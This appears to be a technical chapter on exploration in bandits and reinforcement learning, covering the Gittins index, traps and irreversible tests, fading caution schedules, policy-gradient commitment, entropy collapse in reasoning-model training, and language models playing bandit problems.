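The proof of strong optimality relies on the agent starting with finite uncertainty, which limits how much information it can gain. If some expedition kept offering a substantial expected gain, Inq would keep a substantial chance of completing it and would eventually gain more information than exists. The expected gain from every expedition therefore shrinks to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. As this happens, Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action, even those it rarely takes, over any fixed number of rounds. As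 long as a neglected action might still have a surprising result, the expected information gain stays above zero, and so does the chance of testing it.

Cohen and colleagues compared a simplified version of Inq with Thompson sampling and another exploring Bayesian agent, BayesExp, in small grid worlds where the agent must find a source of reward. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three performed similarly. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which often acted randomly when the hypothesis it was following put the reward out of reach. The simplified Inq planned only six steps ahead, and the reward source did not change, so these experiments do not test the long-run guarantee.

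The full form of Inq is not computable, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, even if it acts at random. Their theorem also requires that the agent not become ever more far-sighted, which geometric discounting ensures. If the effective horizon keeps growing, the agent has to predict ever further ahead and may never learn fast enough to do so. They suspect that strong optimality is impossible in that case but have not proved it.

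## When stopping early is the best choice

The lower bounds in the earlier sections concern a rule's performance in its worst environment as the horizon grows, in settings where a bad test loses only one round's reward. But many experimenters have good reason to think some environments are likelier than others, care more about early rewards, have few rounds left, or face tests whose effects they can't undo. In any of these cases, the best policy may abandon an action that is in fact the better one.

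### The Gittins index

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms, one of which it knows gives a reward of 0.6 every round. The other is a Bernoulli arm, and the agent considers every mean reward between 0 and 1 equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing the known arm gives a total discounted reward of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

A greedy agent never tries the unknown arm, because its expected average is only 0.5. But the agent could play it once, then keep playing it if the reward is 1 and return to the known arm if the reward is 0. The first play loses 0.1 on average compared with the known arm. Half the time the reward is 1, which raises the unknown arm's expected average to 2/3, or 0.067 more than the known arm's. The later rounds have a total weight of 9, so this advantage adds up to 0.6. On average, the plan gains 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 over always playing the known arm.

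The Gittins index rates an arm with this freedom to quit included. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines it as

index = maximum over stopping rules of (expected discounted reward until stopping) / (expected discounted number of plays until stopping)

It is also the highest fee per play that a gambler would accept for playing the arm with the right to stop at any time. For the unknown arm, better stopping rules give higher ratios:

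| Stopping rule | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Stop after one play | 0.500 |
| Stop if the first play pays 0, otherwise never stop | 0.636 |
| Stop at the first 0 | 0.677 |
| Best possible rule | 0.703 |

John Gittins proved in the 1970s that always playing the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward. The result surprised people because each arm's index depends only on that arm. Weber retells Peter Whittle's story of an eminent researcher who said the bandit problem could not be solved.

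The index gives extra weight to arms with little data. With a discount factor of 0.9, an arm with one success and two failures has an index of 0.5163, and one with five successes and six failures has an index of 0.5156. The agent should play the first arm, even though its expected average is lower (0.40 against 0.46).

*The Gittins Index* (2025) states a stronger form of the theorem, that a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. An agent that explores more by picking arms with a lower index therefore earns less on average. The theorem requires a constant discount factor and arms that don't change while the agent isn't playing them, so it doesn't cover the changing arms of the previous section.

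### Dropping the better arm for good

In Weber's table, the unknown arm starts with an index of 0.7029, so the agent tries it. If the first play fails, the index falls to 0.5001 and the agent switches to the known arm. After that, the unknown arm's record and index don't change, so the agent never tries it again.

The abandoned arm may well have been better. The prior gives a 40% chance that its average is above 0.6. The mean across such arms is 0.8, so they fail the first play 20% of the time. In 8% of all cases, the agent therefore drops a better arm after one play. It can also drop one later, for example after one success and two failures. If the agent follows the table, these later drops raise the total to just over 12% within thirteen plays, or about three in ten of the better arms.

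A second test after the first failure would still be a mistake. The arm's expected average is now 1/3, so another play loses 0.267 on average. The arm has a 16% chance of being better, and if it is, it is better by 0.133 on average. One more play would reveal much less than the arm's exact average, but even if it revealed that, the agent would gain only 0.16 × 0.133 = 0.021 per later round. That is worth 0.19 in total, which is less than the 0.267 lost by playing the arm again.

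This calculation depends on how much the future counts. Without discounting but with only 13 rounds left, perfect information would be worth at most 12 × 0.021 = 0.26, still less than the test loses. With 1,000 rounds left, the agent should keep testing. For example, quitting at the next failure but keeping the arm for good after three successes in a row gains about 6 on average. The same plan gains 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.99 and an unlimited horizon.

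Discounting also changes how serious the mistake looks. Suppose the unknown arm pays on 90% of plays. In one run out of ten the first play fails, and the agent then loses 0.3 in every later round. This adds about 30,000 to the expected regret over a million rounds, and the regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same mistake loses 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 when it happens, or 0.27 on average, out of a best possible total of 9. The 0.27 figure is right if, for example, the problem has a 10% chance of ending after each round. If the problem will last a million rounds, the agent is using the wrong discount factor.

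### Incomplete learning

The same thing can happen when both arms are unknown. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at either. Unlike the greedy shop in an earlier section, this one maximises expected discounted profit, taking into account what it learns from each sale or missed sale. It still eventually settles on one price, and with positive probability it settles on the less profitable one, which economists call incomplete learning. Two identical shops can therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

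Weber's table shows how the agent can end up playing the worse arm forever. Suppose the agent knows nothing about either arm, one pays on 70% of plays and the other on 90%, and the agent starts with the better one. In a tenth of runs, the first play fails and the better arm's index drops to 0.5001. The agent returns to it only if the other arm's index falls that low. If the other arm succeeds on its first play, that can't happen until it has two more failures than successes. By the gambler's ruin formula, an arm that pays on 70% of plays has a 64% chance of succeeding on its first play and never falling that far behind. The agent therefore plays the worse arm forever in at least 6% of runs.

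This doesn't contradict the earlier lower bounds. Rothschild's shop maximises discounted profit averaged over its prior, so an environment that makes it fail counts only in proportion to its prior probability.

More patient agents lose less reward to incomplete learning. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the average discounted reward of every Bayes-optimal bandit policy approaches what the agent would earn if it knew the best arm. The result covers arms with a finite number of possible payoffs, under a condition on the prior. For any chosen margin, a single discount factor brings the reward that close, whatever the arms' true average payoffs are.

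The proof compares the optimal policy with one that experiments for a limited time and then commits. For a patient agent, the experiments take up little of the total discounted weight. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9999, the first 500 rounds carry less than 5% of it. An optimal agent can still settle on the worse arm at any discount factor below 1, but its average discounted loss per round becomes negligible as the discount factor approaches 1.

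### Tests that can't be undone

In a bandit, testing a bad arm loses some reward, but the agent can play another arm in the next round. In other environments, one action can lead to a trap, a group of states that the agent can never leave.

Suppose a machine earns 0.5 per round and has a button that nobody has pressed. In one world, pressing it raises the earnings to 1 per round for good. In another, it breaks the machine, which then earns 0 forever. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses the button. If it does so at the start of round t, it has already lost 0.5 × (t − 1) in the good world, and in the bad world it will lose 0.5 in every round from t on. Over T rounds, the two losses add up to 0.5 × T whatever t is, even if the agent never presses the button. Every rule, including one that decides at random, therefore has regret of at least T/4 in one of these worlds. Exploration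 cannot reduce this to the √T regret of ordinary bandits, because the agent can only learn which world it is in by pressing the button, and it cannot undo the press.

Asymptotic optimality, the long-run standard from the previous section, avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position. After the machine breaks, every policy earns 0, so the agent counts as optimal. An agent that never presses the button keeps earning 0.5, but in the good world it falls short of the best policy by 0.5 every round, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent stuck in an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal. They say this seems unavoidable when learning in environments with traps, and that it also affects PAC algorithms for MDPs.

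### Why asymptotically optimal agents risk destruction

Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then with probability 1 it is eventually either destroyed or unable to reach any situation where it could be destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't harm itself has also lost many ordinary abilities.

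The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. The proof has two parts:

1. The agent must try everything. Suppose a certain situation keeps recurring, and the agent carries out some plan from there only n times. In an alternative environment, everything is the same until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, after which every reward is the maximum. As in the up/down proof, the agent never finds out, which strong optimality forbids. It must therefore carry out every computable plan, of every length, infinitely often from every recurring situation that a program can recognise.
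2. Some plan is dangerous. If destruction stays within reach, there is a recurring situation from which some plan destroys the agent with at least a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, the agent survives 100 attempts with a probability of 37% and 1,000 attempts with a probability of 0.004%. Infinitely many attempts destroy it for certain.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, where destruction must either happen or stop being within reach in a fixed share of rounds. Thompson sampling and Inq both try everything in the sense of step 1, even where a heaven exists.

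Some tests here are fatal, unlike those in the up/down example, so an agent can't meet the standard safely. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing out on a lot.

AIXI may avoid this outcome because it can stop exploring. The previous section treated stopping as a failure, but Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable, since more exploration may not be worth the risk.

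The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. An agent that already knows certain actions are fatal can give up on environments where those actions lead to heaven, so it does not need to try them. How it could get that knowledge is a separate problem.

### Asking someone who knows

A mentor is one source of information. In the button example, an agent that can ask someone who knows what the button does needs only one question to avoid the regret of T/4.

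Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. It normally follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs, but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. If its effective horizon is bounded, it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert, and the probability that it defers to the mentor shrinks to zero. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

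Mentee isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, because it may never learn about actions that the mentor avoids. Its exploration is also only as safe as the mentor's choices. Another approach lets a person block dangerous actions as they come up, which interferes less with the agent. Cohen and colleagues prefer it where people can recognise the danger, but they doubt that people always can. For example, a mentor may avoid a complicated fatal sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar.

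*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that never gets to restart in an MDP with traps and possibly infinitely many states. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The paper proves that the agent's regret per round and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero, assuming that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

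### Caution that lasts too long

Without a mentor, an agent can protect itself by assuming the worst about actions it knows little about. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines when this helps and when it becomes a mistake. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and rates each action by a low quantile of its value. At the 0.1 quantile, for example, the agent is 90% sure that the action's true value is at least as high as the rating.

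In one of their examples, a safe action always gives the same reward, and a risky one leads permanently to either a good state or a bad one. Suppose the safe action gives 0.3, the good state gives 1 per round, the bad state gives −1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the good state has a probability of 80%. An agent that maximises its expected reward takes the risky action. If it ends up in the bad state, it gets 12 less than the safe action would have given. A cautious agent, with a quantile of 0.2 or lower, takes the safe action. If the risky action would have led to the good state, the cautious agent gets 6 less than it could have. Caution halves the worst loss but raises the expected loss from 2.4 to 4.8, so it is the right choice only for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

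The second example adds a harmless test that takes one round, gives no reward, and reveals whether the risky action leads to the good state. Afterwards the agent can still choose the safe action, which gives 0.3 per round. The bad state now gives 0, and the other numbers are the same. If the test shows that the risky action leads to the bad state, the agent has lost only 0.3 by testing. If it shows that the action leads to the good state, the agent's value rises from 3 to 8.1. An agent that averages over both cases, and knows that the test will reveal the answer, expects 7.0 from testing.

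The cautious agent never takes the test. At a quantile of 0.2 or lower, it values the risky action as if that action led to the bad state, so it expects to play safe whatever the test shows. Testing then seems to waste a round, which is worth 2.7 instead of 3. Even if the agent understood that the test would settle the question, it would refuse, because in the worst fifth of cases the test only confirms that the risky action leads to the bad state. The safe action gives the same result in both worlds, so the agent's beliefs never change and it plays safe every round. Song and colleagues call this a self-confirming trap. If the good state is reachable, the agent loses 5.1 in value every round, so its regret grows linearly.

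The agent never tests because it stays equally cautious however long it goes without learning anything. Unlike incomplete learning, this isn't optimal for a discounting agent with the same prior. Irreversibility doesn't justify it either, since the test closes off no options.

### Letting caution fade

Song and colleagues therefore let the quantile rise over time. Their algorithm revises its plan at random moments, on average every 1/(1 − γ) rounds. At the k-th revision, the quantile for each state-action pair is

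α = max(1 − δ × r × ln(2k)/√k, minimum quantile)

where r is the pair's number of visits divided by the average over all pairs, and δ sets how strongly the algorithm favours caution. With δ = 2 and a minimum of 0.1, a pair with an average number of visits has a quantile of 0.1 at the 100th revision, 0.52 at the 1,000th and 0.80 at the 10,000th. A pair with a tenth as many visits is already at 0.89 at the 100th. Quantiles above 0.5 make the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know, so it becomes willing to test neglected actions.

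This algorithm's regret, averaged over the prior, is of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Its regret could still be large in environments with low prior probability.

In simulations, Song and colleagues compared the schedule with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with a form of Thompson sampling. In a 10-state RiverSwim, agents with fixed quantiles stayed near the start and their regret grew roughly linearly, while agents using the schedule reached the far end. Moderate caution helped in a grid where a shortcut usually sent the agent into a hole. The fixed quantiles and the schedule all had less regret there than Thompson sampling, and 0.3 was generally better than 0.5, but the most cautious setting, 0.1, sometimes did worse than 0.3.

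The agent could climb out of these holes, with a 20% chance at each attempt, so the simulations tested only mistakes it could recover from. The regret bound doesn't protect against permanent mistakes, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. If an agent takes the risky action in the first example and gets stuck in the bad state forever, it has no further regret by this measure. The algorithm also becomes more willing to take such risks as its caution fades, so when mistakes are irreversible, the agent still needs some other reason to leave certain actions untested.

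## Learning systems that stop exploring on their own

The agents in the previous section stopped testing an arm because another test would have lost more than it gained. Many learning systems never make that comparison. They choose actions partly at random, and exploration can end just because that randomness fades as they learn.

### Schedules that fade too fast

Take the greedy agent that gets stuck on an arm paying 1/2 because the better arm, which pays 1 with probability 3/4, gave 0 on its first draw. Now let the agent choose by coin flip in round t with probability 1/t² and exploit otherwise. Until it returns to the better arm, it plays that arm in round t with probability 1/(2t²). The chance that it never does so after round 1 is

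(1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/18) × (1 − 1/32) × … ≈ 0.72

If the agent instead flips a coin with probability 1/t in round t, the chance that it never tests the better arm from round 2 through round T is about 1.13/√T, which is 1.1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million. From any starting round, this chance shrinks to zero as T grows, so the agent tests the better arm infinitely often.

The expected number of random tests is the sum of their probabilities. From round 2 on, the terms 1/(2t²) add up to only 0.32, while the sum of the terms 1/(2t) grows without limit, roughly as half of log T over T rounds. The Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two standard results in probability, show that if the random choices are independent, the agent tries an action infinitely often when its probabilities sum to infinity and only finitely often when they don't. The probabilities in a learning system depend on its earlier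 rewards, so the choices aren't independent. *Small steps no more* (2025) uses an extended version of the lemmas, in which the agent tries an action infinitely often in exactly those runs where the action's probabilities sum to infinity.

An agent can try an arm infinitely often and still not try it often enough. The 1/t schedule makes about seven random tests in a million rounds, but the Lai–Robbins minimum for a gap of 0.1 is about 2,760. To reach that minimum by random tests alone, the probability of testing would have to fall like 400/t, or 4/(Δ²t) in general, and the agent can't set the constant 4/Δ² without knowing the gap Δ.

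### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a schedule. The agent keeps a number θ(a), called a preference, for each arm and plays arm a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / (sum of exp(θ(b)) over all arms b)

This formula is called the softmax. In the plain version of the method, playing arm a and receiving reward r raises θ(a) by η × (1 − π(a)) × r and lowers θ(b) for every other arm b by η × π(b) × r, where η is the learning rate. On average these changes increase the expected reward. But if all rewards are positive, every play makes the chosen arm more likely, even if it is the worst one.

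The natural policy gradient, which the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO build on, is a variant that raises θ(a) by η × r/π(a) and leaves the other preferences alone. Its steps don't shrink as an arm becomes dominant, so the agent can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose two arms always give rewards of 1 and 0.5, the learning rate is 1, and both arms start with a probability of one half. The table shows what happens if the agent happens to play only the worse arm at first.

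| Plays of the worse arm in a row | Chance of the better arm next, plain method | Chance of the better arm next, natural method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 27% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 0.27% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1 in 10^22 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | below 1 in 10^200 |

Under the plain method, the chance of switching arms after n plays of the worse arm falls like 1/n. These chances sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to switch eventually. Under the natural method, they fall exponentially and sum to about 0.66. Multiplying the chances of staying gives a 48% chance that an agent starting with the worse arm never switches. Half of all runs start with the worse arm, so the agent plays only that arm in 24% of runs and loses at least 0.12 per round on average. The rewards have no noise, so a greedy agent that tried each arm once would always find the better one.

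Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this comparison into a general test. If the probability of all other arms would shrink like 1/n^α when the agent plays one arm forever, the method's "committal rate" on that arm is α. The plain method has a rate of 1. The natural method has an infinite rate, as does a third method that rescales each gradient to a fixed length. They proved that a method can be certain to find the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse arm. This is the same boundary as in the schedules, since the sum of 1/n^α is infinite only when α is at most 1.

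A low committal rate isn't sufficient for learning, because a method that never changes its preferences has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. A high rate also has the benefit of speed. If a method commits to the best arm no faster than to some worse arm, it can't both be certain to succeed and converge faster than 1/t. When the agent can compute the exact gradient, the natural method is preferable because it converges exponentially fast, while the plain one converges only like 1/t. When the agent has to sample, the plain method is preferable.

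These results assume rewards without noise. Mei and colleagues use them to explain why popular algorithms give very different results when the random seed changes, and they suggest training several copies and keeping the best. If each copy has a 24% chance of failing, the chance that all five of them fail is about 0.08%.

### The effect of a baseline

Programmers usually subtract a number, called a baseline, from each reward before the update. This leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce its noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the choice of baseline can also determine whether the agent gets stuck.

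Their simplest bandit has two arms that always pay 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the natural method treats the worthless arm's reward as +1, so every play of that arm makes it more likely. They ran the method 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. It ended on the worthless arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, with more failures at larger steps, though larger steps also settled sooner. If the agent begins with a preference θ₀ of at most 0 for the better arm, a step size of α and a negative baseline b, the chance that it plays the worthless arm forever is at least

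(1 − e^(θ₀)) × (1 − e^(θ₀ + αb))^(−1/(αb))

With θ₀ = −1, α = 0.5 and b = −1, this is 38%, and the true chance is 48%.

Any baseline strictly between 0 and 1 prevents the failure in this bandit. A baseline of 0.5, for example, turns the worthless arm's reward into −0.5, so playing that arm makes the agent less likely to choose it again. But the baseline that minimises noise can still let an agent settle permanently on the second-best arm, as Chung and colleagues show with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0. That baseline can lie below 0.7, in which case the second-best arm gains probability whenever the agent plays it. Another baseline makes the updates noisier but guarantees that the agent finds the best arm.

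A common baseline is the average reward of the agent's current policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that this baseline can make the natural policy gradient method converge to the best policy when rewards have no noise. It suggests that the baseline may help more by making updates less committal than by reducing their variance. The agent can also choose its actions from a separate distribution that always gives every arm enough probability. Chung and colleagues proved that this is also sufficient for convergence, because the agent's mistakes no longer determine what it sees next.

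### Why the plain method recovers

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that the plain softmax method finds the best arm with certainty, even with noisy rewards, if the learning rate is a small enough constant. *Small steps no more* extended this to any constant learning rate. Its proof first shows that the agent can't play a single arm forever:

1. Suppose that after some round the agent plays only arm i. By the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, the probabilities of all other arms then have a finite sum.
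2. Each play of arm i changes its preference by at most a constant times 1 − π(i), which is the total probability of the other arms. The preference of arm i therefore moves only a finite distance, and so do the others.
3. If all preferences stay within finite limits, every arm keeps at least some fixed probability. Such probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent plays every arm infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

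So at least two arms are pulled infinitely often. Suppose the best arm is not one of them. The worst of these arms then loses preference on average, while the best arm's preference stays bounded, so the best arm's probability stays above a fixed fraction of that arm's probability. That arm's probabilities sum to infinity over time, so the best arm's do too. The best arm is therefore pulled infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

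The theorem covers bandits with a finite number of arms, bounded rewards and no two arms with the same average reward. The last condition may be unnecessary, but that is still a conjecture. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to arms described by features, under conditions on those features. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves a continuous-time version. These results do not automatically extend to MDPs.

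Because the loss per round is bounded, convergence with probability 1 also makes regret sublinear in every such bandit. But it doesn't limit the waiting time. With the arms that always pay 1 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 100, half of all runs play the worse arm first. In those runs, the worse arm's preference jumps to 50 above the better arm's, and the probability of playing the better arm drops to e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22. The agent is certain to play the better arm eventually, but the wait will probably be longer than any real application could last.

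Experiments in *Small steps no more* show a milder form of the problem. They used four arms with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran the method ten times for a million rounds at each learning rate. All runs converged at rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one run was still far from the optimum at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The earlier theorem for small rates would have required a rate below 0.00007, a much stricter condition than necessary here.

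Low regret needs a smaller learning rate than convergence does. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves logarithmic regret for rates of order

(smallest gap)² / (largest gap × log T)

Ignoring constants, the required learning rate for two arms with a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds is about 0.007, and his regret bound at this rate is about 2,600. The Lai–Robbins minimum for normal rewards with variance 1 is about 276. He calls the learning-rate requirement disappointing. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), the continuous-time counterpart, cites a 2025 result that regret can fail to be logarithmic once the learning rate exceeds the gap. As with explore-then-commit, a good learning rate depends on the gap, which the agent doesn't know.

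### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Language models that write out their reasoning often learn by a form of policy gradient. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the text of the correct ones more likely. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It can learn only from answers it happens to write.

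Suppose a model has a 5% probability of beginning a proof in a particular promising way. The chance that it never does so in 64 attempts is about 4%. If training on other methods has reduced the probability to 0.1%, that chance rises to about 94%, and training can't reinforce a method the model never tries.

Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy, which measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible next tokens:

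H = −(sum of π(a) × log π(a) over all tokens a)

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token. With two possible tokens, it is 0.69 if they are equally likely, 0.33 if the odds are 90 to 10, and 0.06 if they are 99 to 1. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages entropy over the tokens of each response and over many questions to describe how much a model still explores.

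Entropy collapse is a fall in this average early in training. According to *R^3* (2026), Cui and colleagues observed in 2025 that the collapse limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues found that many of the leading training algorithms naturally reduce entropy during training. Details such as numerical precision also had a significant effect.

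*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one training run in which a search agent stopped exploring. Its entropy, measured in natural logarithms, fell from around 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. This is like going from odds of 95 to 5 between two tokens at every position to odds of 99 to 1. The process reinforces itself because rewarded choices become more likely, which leaves fewer alternatives to reward. A single run of one agent can't establish how common or severe this collapse is elsewhere.

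Low entropy is fine once a model has found the best method, because the model should then use that method nearly every time, just as a good bandit agent ends up playing one arm. Low entropy does harm when it sets in before the model has tried something better. The best evidence for this harm comes from Petrenko and colleagues, whose training methods kept entropy up and produced models that performed better and could keep learning in new environments.

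One remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability more widely. *PAEC* (2026) explains why a uniform bonus works badly for long reasoning. Suppose a model gives one token 99% probability. If the remaining 1% goes to a single sensible alternative, entropy is 0.056. If it is split equally among 100,000 other tokens, most of them nonsense, entropy is 0.171, so the bonus is about three times as large. In a 1,000-token answer, the model would then choose one of those other tokens about ten times. *PAEC* instead sets a lower limit on entropy only at positions where the choice of token affects the rest of the reasoning. *R^3* reports related work on these "forking tokens", a small set of uncertain positions that disproportionately influence how varied the reasoning is.

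Other remedies change which answers earn credit. REPO, one of the two methods that Petrenko and colleagues propose, adjusts the estimate of how much better an answer was than expected, so that training also regulates entropy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that gives a bonus to final answers the model has rarely produced, in the style of the UCB algorithm. The model can't earn this bonus by wording the same answer differently.

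### Language models as bandit players

A language model can also play a bandit without further training. A program puts a description of the problem and the results so far into a prompt, the model chooses the next arm, and the program adds the reward to the results. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way. Their main test problem had five Bernoulli arms, one with an average reward of 0.6 and four with 0.4.

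They looked for suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at round t if the player never chooses the best arm in round t or later, and t is usually set at the halfway point. A suffix failure suggests that the player is stuck, but it doesn't prove that the player would never return to the best arm.

The results for GPT-4 over 100 rounds show why this measure is useful. The reward column lists the median across runs, scaled so that always playing the best arm averages 1 and never playing it averages 0.

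| Player | Runs | Suffix failures | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1,000 | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 10 | 0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, most helpful prompt | 10 | 0% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB but failed in half of its ten runs. Some runs settled on the best arm almost at once and others rarely chose it, so the reward over 100 rounds didn't reveal the problem. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80% could easily produce five failures. In a longer test of 20 runs with 500 rounds each, more than 60% of runs had suffix failures, and GPT-4 earned much less reward than the standard algorithms.

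When the prompt asked GPT-4 for a probability for each arm and a program used those probabilities to choose an arm at random, GPT-4 explored too much. It kept playing all five arms about equally often and never concentrated on the good one.

Only one combination of model and prompt avoided both failures: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's play count and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of its 40 runs, each 200 rounds long. The rate was 12% when the prompt listed the raw past results instead of summarizing them. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still. On an easier problem with four arms and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 prompts did well by playing almost greedily.

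Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter too. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximise reward either "by pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success or "by finding out which arm" had it. With the first wording, the models often committed early to worse arms. GPT-4 did best with the second. On two arms, it was competitive with standard algorithms when the arms' chances of success differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2.

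### Training that makes models greedier

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on bandits to teach them to explore. They trained some versions on written examples of UCB's calculations and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward for high payoffs, low regret, or choosing the same arm as UCB.

Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs lasted 300. The table below shows the results over 64 test runs for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained and tested on five arms with normally distributed rewards. The last column counts runs in which the player never chose the best arm from round 150 on.

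| Player | Average reward | Greedy choices | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 |
| Reinforcement on bandit payoffs | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement on regret | 1.01 | 95.8% | 4 |
| Examples of UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 |
| Reinforcement for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 |

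Every kind of training raised the average reward but also introduced suffix failures. The untrained model had none because it spread its plays more widely and never fully exploited what it had found. The model rewarded for matching UCB had six. If training made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 70 chance that all six came from the trained model rather than the untrained one. UCB itself had three failures, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance.

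The written reasoning of the model that learned to match UCB helps to explain the change. UCB with the setting used here adds 0.5 × √(log t / n) to an arm's average after n plays, where t is the current round. In 98% of its responses, the trained model mentioned a different bonus:

0.5 × √(log(n + 1) / n)

The learned formula's bonus depends only on the arm's own plays, so it doesn't grow while the arm is idle. Suppose that by round 300 one arm has been played twice with an average reward of 0.4, and the leading arm has been played 290 times with an average of 1.0. UCB rates the neglected arm at 1.24 and the leader at 1.07, so it tries the neglected arm again. The learned formula rates them at 0.77 and 1.07, so it won't return to the neglected arm unless the leader's average falls. Dann and colleagues' UBEV can also abandon an action, but with a chosen limit on the probability of losing the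 best one. The learned formula has no such limit. The model also made arithmetic errors, and when it departed from its own formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

The reward for matching UCB encouraged this shortcut. UCB itself chose the greedy arm in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model that always chose the greedy arm would earn most of the reward without learning when to explore. The short training runs may also have contributed, since they leave few rounds to benefit from what a test reveals. Even over 300 rounds, the greedier models earned more on average, so the suffix failures matter most to someone who plans to use these models for much longer or can't tolerate an occasional very bad run.

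The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve when its reward depended on regret, although it could learn with UCB as a teacher. The models that learned from examples were trained only on rewards of 0 and 1. They made systematic errors when rewards could be negative and did badly on some problems with normally distributed rewards.

### Choosing between peers

Models increasingly work in teams, where an agent must decide which other agent to consult. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, modeled this choice as a two-armed bandit. In each of 50 rounds, a model passed an arithmetic question to either peer A, which answered correctly with probability 0.6, or peer B, with probability 0.5. The prompt included each peer's record and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

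In most of their 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 sent nearly all questions to one peer, often the worse one. UCB shifted its choices much more gradually. This test alone doesn't show that the models made a serious mistake. Always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers per run on average. By the Lai–Robbins formula, telling averages of 0.5 and 0.6 apart would take about 190 questions to the worse peer, more than the whole run.

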